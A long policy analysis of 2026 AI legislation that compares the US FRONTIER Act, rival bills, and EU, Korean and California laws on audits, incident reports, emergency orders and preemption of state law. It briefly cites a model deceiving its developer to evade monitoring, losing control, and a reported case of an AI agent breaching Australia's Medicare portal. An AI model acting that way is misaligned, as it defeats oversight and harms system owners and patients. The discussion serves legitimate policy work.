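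The division won over some critics. Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he still expected it to be hard to pass. Trahan's office collected that praise for a press release, so it isn't a fair sample of opinion. But Bullock's change of mind is informative because he had opposed the earlier version in print.

To do this, the sponsors gave up the workforce title, which dealt with job loss. People in the message test described earlier found job loss the most compelling reason to act on AI. Congress could pass the workforce provisions separately, but their supporters can no longer use the frontier rules to help pass them.

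### Where four harms would fall

| Harm | EU AI Act | South Korea's act | California's separate laws | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that rejects women | High-risk duties from December 2027 | High-impact duties, with fines on hold | Discrimination law, with regulations on automated decisions | No rule |
| A companion chatbot that harms a child | Must disclose that it is AI; banned if it exploits a child's age and causes significant harm | Must disclose that it is AI | Specific safeguards and a right to sue | No rule |
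| Layoffs caused by automation | No rule | No duty on employers | No rule in the laws described here | Employer must disclose AI's part in mass layoffs |
| A frontier model that helps make a weapon | Testing and risk reduction above 10^25 operations | Risk management above 10^26 operations | Published framework and incident reports above 10^26 | Similar duties, plus independent audits |

No structure covers all four harms well. The EU's act is the broadest, but it does nothing about jobs lost to automation. That may be sensible, since unemployment insurance and retraining can help people however they lost their jobs. But a politician who promotes an act like the EU's as protection against job loss would mislead voters.

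California's short chatbot law protects children better than the EU's long AI act, at least on paper. Under the EU act, proving that a chatbot exploited a child's age and caused significant harm could take years. It is much easier to check whether a company had a procedure for suicidal users, as California's law requires.

The drug-discovery system that researchers repurposed to design chemical weapons would probably fall outside all four. It used far less computation than a frontier model, and the EU exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. A legislature could close this gap under any structure by adding a duty for specialised tools that can design pathogens or poisons, but someone has to notice it first. Gaps are somewhat easier to spot with a single act, because a committee can go through one list of harms and check which clause covers each.

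### Delay, updating and small firms

The danger that one troubled part of a single act will hold up the rest is much greater before the act passes than after. In the EU, this happened less than critics might expect, because each part of the act had its own starting date. But nothing in the June draft could take effect until Congress agreed on all of it, including the most divisive clause. *Congress needs an AI framework now*, a 2026 commentary in Fortune, warns that federal legislation in general is at risk from a single divisive issue, the displacement of state laws.

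How easily AI law can be updated depends more on who can change it than on the number of statutes. The European Commission can adjust the EU AI Act's computing threshold and add uses to its high-risk list without a new act, although Parliament and the member states can object. New bans need full legislation. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that postponed the high-risk duties. They entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, only six days before those duties would have begun, so a careful company had to prepare for the original deadline anyway.

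One advantage of separate laws is that California's legislature can amend its chatbot law without touching SB 53, but it has to pass a bill each time. Bullock notes that Illinois's frontier law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so its audits will depend on phrases such as "best practices". The June draft gave the Commerce Department broad power to write rules, and would have ended both the override of state laws and the standards center's authority after three years. An expiry date forces Congress to revisit the law, but if Congress missed the deadline, the federal government would lose its AI regulator just as the states regained their powers.

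What matters most for small firms is whether a duty depends on the company's size or on how its product is used. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small start-ups are exempt from them. The EU's high-risk duties apply even to a ten-person company if it sells hiring software, because biased software harms applicants whatever the size of the company that made it. The July amendments extended some relief, including simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, to companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits. If such a company has a turnover of €150 million, its maximum fine for breaking a high-risk duty is now €4.5 million, down from €15 million.

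Separate statutes also cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a company with $1 million in revenue sells hiring software in five states, and a lawyer charges $20,000 to check each state's rules. The company would spend $100,000, or 10% of its revenue, while a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% on the same advice. A single national act would save the small firm most of that money if it replaced the state rules on hiring. The June draft mainly targeted laws on developing models, so the firm would still have needed much of the advice.

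### Which structure can pass

A broad bill has more parts for someone to object to, so dividing it makes it more likely that at least some of it passes. Suppose a bill has four parts, each with an independent 60% chance of winning a majority, and the whole bill fails if any part does. The chance that it passes is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If sponsors introduce the parts separately, the chance that all four pass is still 13%, but the chance that at least one passes is 97%.

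Combining bills helps when legislators want different things. Suppose that in a chamber of 100, 40 members want a bill on children's chatbots, 35 want one on frontier models, and 25 oppose both. If each group sees the other's bill as an unnecessary burden, both bills fail on their own. A combined bill passes 75 to 25 if each group will accept the other's measure to get its own. The June draft relied on a bargain like this, in which Obernolte accepted strict duties and Trahan accepted limits on the states. The FRONTIER Act keeps a smaller version of this exchange.

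So far, there is clearer evidence for keeping laws modest than for choosing either one law or several. South Korea passed a single act with tiny fines, and California passed a frontier law that requires roughly what companies already did. On 16 September, the US House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs that only requires state regulators to consider a new standard for charging data centres, the Associated Press reported. The EU passed a demanding act but then postponed its most demanding parts, in a package that Parliament approved by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

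For the Congress that meets in January 2027, several bills planned together look more promising than one large bill. One could cover frontier models, another could cover children's chatbots, and a third could cover decisions about jobs and loans. They could share definitions, as California's AI laws have since a 2024 statute gave them a common definition of "artificial intelligence". Each bill should displace state law only on the subject it regulates, which would answer Bullock's objection to the June draft.

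If the plan is split into several bills, Congress may pass the easiest one and forget the others. Sponsors can make that harder by publishing the whole plan at the start, with a named committee and a target date for each harm, so that people can see that a child-safety bill still in committee a year later is late. If two of the bills each have a bloc of supporters but neither has a majority, the sponsors should recombine them.

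## Assigning duties, enforcement and jurisdiction

Whichever structure a legislature picks, each law has to specify who must act, who checks, and what officials can do to a company that doesn't comply. In late 2026, three proposals in Congress did this for frontier models, all aimed at catastrophic risk. The most detailed by far is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service, so the details of the July bill may still change.

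On the same day, three other House members published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill with safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority", but the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a third bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

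Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any that are still pending will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them under a Democratic majority.

### Which developers owe which duties

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers, and developers in higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below. Revenue and spending are totals for the previous 36 months.

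| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety plan, a yearly outside audit, registration, and quarterly summaries of the risks from models used inside the company |
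| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | A government-licensed organisation that judges whether the company's precautions are good enough |

A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would stay at the bottom, with no duty to write a safety plan or hire an auditor, although its models might be as dangerous as any other company's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, mentions a company that could end up in this position. Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion and planned to sell nothing until it had built superhuman AI. A test based on spending alone would close this gap.

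A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computation. If a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations today needed only a quarter as many two years from now, only Congress could bring the new models under the law.

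### Safety plans and the people who check them

A large developer's plan would have to explain which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements would address Bullock's complaint that a company can comply with California's law by publishing a bare-bones plan.

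Every year an outside auditor would check whether the developer had followed its plan. The auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The audit would be useful but limited, because a developer can follow a bad plan. If the plan promises to ask a model ten questions about pathogens, the auditor would check that the developer asked them, not whether ten questions are enough.

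That is why very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, which would judge at least every six months whether the precautions were adequate. The standard is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The natural way to read this is as a comparison of expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do, the model passes when

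*B* > *pH*.

A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass a cost-benefit test if its chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe were below 10%. Many voters would be horrified by a 9% chance, and the people killed might not be those who benefited. Developers also have a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits. Congress could add a maximum probability of catastrophe that applies regardless of the benefits, as Price's comparison with aviation suggests.

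An organisation that found the precautions inadequate could recommend changes but not order them. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response, and the organisation would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide by rule when a correction is compulsory.

The independence of these organisations is also doubtful. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay their assessors, though only from those with a licence, so an assessor who wants to be hired again would have a reason to be lenient.

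The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to be poorly protected, unless the organisation had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the organisation only over a death or serious injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable, since a single disaster would bankrupt any auditing firm and insurers might refuse to cover it. But under these rules, a merely careless organisation would risk only its licence.

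*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a different design. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies every day, where they could see decisions as they are made but might grow friendly with the people they watch. Congress could adopt part of this idea cheaply by having the Under Secretary assign a licensed organisation to each developer.

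The same rules on auditors' independence, fees and access to records could apply to hiring software and frontier models, but the two would need different tests, for the reasons given earlier. A shared safety plan makes sense only where one company can prevent both current and catastrophic harm. For example, a developer that runs its own chatbot could add a chapter on child safety to the plan it already has to publish.

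### Incident reports

A developer would have to report a *critical safety incident* to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. The June draft had allowed 15 days. Any of these events would count:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or copies them;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
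- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most of these don't require any harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so officials would hear about near misses. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. If an agent broke into another company's computers but stopped when an engineer told it to, the developer's lawyers could argue that it was never out of control.

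One office could usefully take reports about both kinds of harm, because a failure that looks trivial at one company may look alarming once officials see it at four. But the two kinds of harm need different deadlines. The theft of a model's weights happens on a particular day, whereas discrimination by hiring software builds up over thousands of decisions, so a regulator would learn more about it from yearly statistics than from a report due within 72 hours.

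### Orders to fix or stop a model

For ordinary violations, the US attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order the company to comply. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive reports could do the same. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, which is about 22% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, but less than 1% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Fines based on turnover, like the EU's, avoid this problem because they rise with a company's revenue.

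The Secretary of Commerce would also have an emergency power to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. It works in stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there isn't time. The order lasts 45 days at most.
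2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which needs written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making new findings.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

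No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. So if the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, no judge would decide whether the suspension had been justified. The hearing is a weak substitute, because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, would judge the Secretary's own order. Allowing a court to review a provisional order after, say, two weeks would still let the government act overnight.

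Developers would get a protection in return, because no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe except through an emergency order. If imminent catastrophe was the Commerce Department's reason for putting export controls on Anthropic's models in June, it would have had to issue an emergency order instead.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes the most practical criticism of powers like these: nobody has settled what evidence would trigger them or whether the shutdown procedure works. The FRONTIER Act's trigger is especially unclear. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, but a catastrophic risk is itself only a chance of harm. On one reading, any model that could help someone make a nerve agent presents such a risk today, while on another,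 someone must be about to use the model that way. Companies and officials would dispute this in the first case, when they had little time to resolve it. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the Secretary to publish the deciding tests in advance. The July text requires the Secretary to apply such tests only if they have already been published, and it does not require them at all for a provisional order.

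An emergency power should not cover most current harms. A minister who could shut down an AI product over a disputed loan would have too much power over business, and a court can order the lender to correct its software through ordinary proceedings.

### Liability and whistleblowers

The FRONTIER Act gives victims no new right to sue a developer, though it leaves general state law in place. The Senate draft might go further, because it would create a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Under the American judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If $10 million of testing would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 10,000, the expected saving is $100 million, so skipping the tests is careless.

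A duty of care can cover dangers that legislators didn't think to list. But courts usually apply it after the harm, which is too late for a catastrophe whose damages no company could pay, so an agency would need the power to enforce it beforehand. The same wording could easily cover harm to a child using a chatbot, but the senators' draft concerns catastrophic risks, and Cruz has described the talks as about biological and nuclear threats.

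Whistleblower protection is the easiest part of the law to apply to both current harms and catastrophic risk. An engineer whose manager buries the results of a bias test or a weapons test needs a safe place to report it and protection from being fired. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could use the confidential channel that lets any member of the public report a critical incident, but the Under Secretary wouldn't have to read the report. The channel also doesn't cover reports that a company is ignoring its own safety plan, and the bill doesn't forbid retaliation. ARI is right that this is a serious omission, especially since outsiders rarely know what happens inside these companies.

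### Three cases

The table shows how the July version of the FRONTIER Act and existing law would handle a chatbot that contributes to a child's self-harm, an AI agent that breaches a government database, and a model that turns out to give serious help with weapons.

| | Chatbot and a child's self-harm | Breach of the Medicare portal | Serious help with weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody, for an individual case | The developer, within 72 hours, if this was a loss of control | A verification organisation, within 72 hours, if it judges the risk imminent |
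| Who investigates | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | The Under Secretary, and the Australian authorities once they know | The Secretary and Under Secretary of Commerce |
| What officials or courts can order | Changes to the chatbot, and damages | An extra safety assessment, and fines for a late report | Suspension or limits on release, development and internal use |
| Where nothing applies | The whole FRONTIER Act | Telling the victim | Specialised tools, and copies that other people have already downloaded |

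A chatbot's effect on one child is not a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, even if the chatbot runs on the world's most powerful model, because the Act requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer therefore does not have to report the harm to the Commerce Department, and the Secretary has no power over the chatbot. A family in California could sue under the state's chatbot law, and a judge could order the company to change its product. From July 2027, that law also requires operators to tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which would show how common the problem is but not what happened to any particular child. In a state without such a law, the family would have to sue under product liability or negligence law and prove that the chatbot helped cause the harm.

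The SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft wouldn't change this, because both concern frontier safety. A child-safety bill would have to require operators to report serious cases, whatever the size of the model.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

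Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to report would depend on whether an agent that enters a system without permission is out of its developer's control. The bill doesn't settle this, though most people would surely say the agent is. If the incident was a loss of control and the developer knew in June, the report would have been due three days later. A report 80 days late could have cost the developer up to $80 million.

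That report would have gone to an American official required to restrict who saw it. The bill does not require anyone to tell the Australian government or the patients. The separate rule on alerting law enforcement within 24 hours applies only if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An emergency order would also have been unavailable for a breach with minor effects, unless officials thought the same agent might soon do something far worse. A short clause would fix the worst of these gaps by requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their model enters without permission. It would protect patients' privacy and give the owner of a power grid early warning of a catastrophe.

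Suppose a developer's own tests show, shortly before release, that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, with help that isn't publicly available. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this danger, but it would not require the developer to report the test result within 72 hours, because nobody has stolen the weights or been hurt, and the model has not escaped or deceived anyone.

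A very large developer's verification organisation would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it judged the danger imminent. A merely large developer has no such organisation, and could wait until its next quarterly summary or the report it publishes when the model is released. A developer in the smallest tier could leave the danger out of its release report, because that report only has to include risk assessments made under a safety plan, which this tier doesn't need. Adding "a test result showing a catastrophic capability" to the list of reportable events would close this gap for any developer that runs the tests.

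Once aware, the Secretary could stop the release or limit it to vetted laboratories, and the order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's output. But if the developer had already published the weights, the order would not bind a stranger who had downloaded a copy and was acting alone. The government therefore has to act before the weights are published. A power to block releases, as in the Senate draft, would work better here than an emergency power that officials may not think to use until the model is out.

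### Floors and ceilings

The United States Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state rules. It can set a federal floor, which allows states to adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not. For example, if federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, California could still require them within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

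The FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling on what states can require of AI developers in disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reports. In its summary of the bill, Lori Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of laws this ceiling is aimed at. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. The SAFE AI Act, in Jacobs's words, would be "a floor – not a ceiling". The Senate draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws.

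Supporters of a ceiling argue that a developer trains a model once for the whole country, so fifty sets of rules for training and testing it would add cost without a matching gain in safety. Ripon Advance reports that avoiding a patchwork of rules was one of the bill's stated aims. A federal agency can also see classified information about weapons, which most state regulators can't. For now, the federal rules would mostly be stricter than the ones they replace. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as focusing on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act covers the same areas, enforces its requirements with daily fines, and adds licensed assessors and emergency orders.

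Opponents are more worried that a federal ceiling would stop states from acting later, if the federal rules went out of date or an administration chose not to enforce them. States have acted while Congress hasn't. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In September ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups wrote to Senate leaders that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". They also asked for compulsory independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government.

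The narrower ceiling in the July bill won over some sceptics. Capitol Releases carries praise from Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing. Purser had been worried about the June draft and still wanted changes. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal law, which partly addresses the fear that the administration would not. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a weak federal judgment could prevent a state from pursuing a stronger case.

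The ban on state incident-reporting rules may be broader than the sponsors intended. The federal duty to report covers only the critical incidents listed above, but the ban covers developers' reports of any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", even if the incident is not catastrophic or the model is not a frontier one. Taken literally, it would stop a state from making developers report chatbot conversations that ended in an adult's suicide, even though federal law would not require those reports. The exception for minors would protect a similar rule about children. Adding a few words to apply Bullock's principle, that federal law should displace state law only on subjects it regulates, would fix this.

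The ceiling may, however, leave states more room than its critics fear. On 18 November California published recommendations for mandatory state safety standards, and Bureau of AI notes that they include emergency shutdowns. The bill would stop a state from requiring approval before release, but it doesn't clearly stop one from banning an unreasonably dangerous model. It also makes the Secretary's emergency power exclusive only among federal officials. But a state that couldn't demand audits or reports would have trouble finding out when a developer had broken its rules.

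### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump had already tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override state rules.

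That draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres and computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The order applies these exemptions only to the proposed legislation, not to the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so saying that it exempts child safety slightly overstates what it does.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, which is hard when Congress has passed no statute on the subject. The order may affect state legislatures mainly by making new AI laws look expensive to defend. It also gives the president more leverage in negotiations over a federal bill, because supporters of a state law can demand less in exchange for giving it up if a court might strike it down anyway.

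### What polls on state laws asked

Both sides of the debate over state AI laws cite polls as evidence of public support. Only 16% of respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll would bar states from regulating AI. In late 2025, a YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, which signed ARI's letter, found that voters opposed putting preemption in a defence bill by about three to one. TechNet's poll found a large majority for the opposite view.

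| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Whether to bar states from regulating AI | 16% would bar them |
| YouGov for the Institute for Family Studies | Whether to add preemption to a defence bill | About three to one against |
| Common Sense Media | Whether there should be both state and federal rules | 73% wanted both |
| TechNet | One national policy, or "50 individual states" each with its own | 71% chose one national policy |
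| Annenberg | Whether the federal government or the states should lead | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

These results conflict much less than they seem to. If 52% want the federal government to lead and only 16% would bar state rules, at least 36% must want federal leadership without a bar on the states, which amounts to a federal floor. TechNet left that option out, so most of these people would have picked the national policy instead. The defence-bill question is biased the other way, because someone could favour national AI rules and still dislike seeing them slipped into a bill about the military.

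The polls show more support for a federal floor than for a general ban on state rules. They are much less useful for judging support for the FRONTIER Act, because none covered a ceiling on a few subjects in exchange for federal rules stricter than most states have. A pollster could describe that exchange fairly and let people choose between it, a federal floor and no federal law. If respondents still supported the floor after hearing that companies might face several sets of audits, Jacobs would have a much better claim to public backing than Obernolte. Many people would probably say they weren't sure, as a third did when Annenberg asked the simpler question.

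### Beyond one country

Even a perfect American law of the usual kind would have failed to deal with the Medicare breach, because the company and the victim were in different countries. Australia can punish a breach of its own systems, but it can't inspect a model in California before release, and it has to find out about an incident before it can respond.

Governments solved a similar problem after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation. Within five months of the accident, countries had agreed on a convention that requires a government to notify others promptly if a nuclear accident may affect them. AI is harder in one respect, because a private company usually learns of a danger first. Under an AI version, each government would need to make its own developers report to it quickly, and then pass the warning on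 to other governments. The FRONTIER Act would cover the first step, reporting to the government, for American developers.

Britain has offered a place to negotiate such a rule. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes the United States, China, Australia and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all the leading developers.

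The compact would also be hard to reach and easy to ignore. The G20 works by consensus and can't enforce what its members agree, and the Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements with companies at home. Britain also has no law that would apply the compact to its own developers. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Waiting makes some sense if it saves companies from conflicting rules, but other governments may take a British proposal on incident reports less seriously while Britain doesn't require them itself. The most useful request is probably small and specific, such as a promise that each government will tell another within three days of learning that a model has entered its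 systems.
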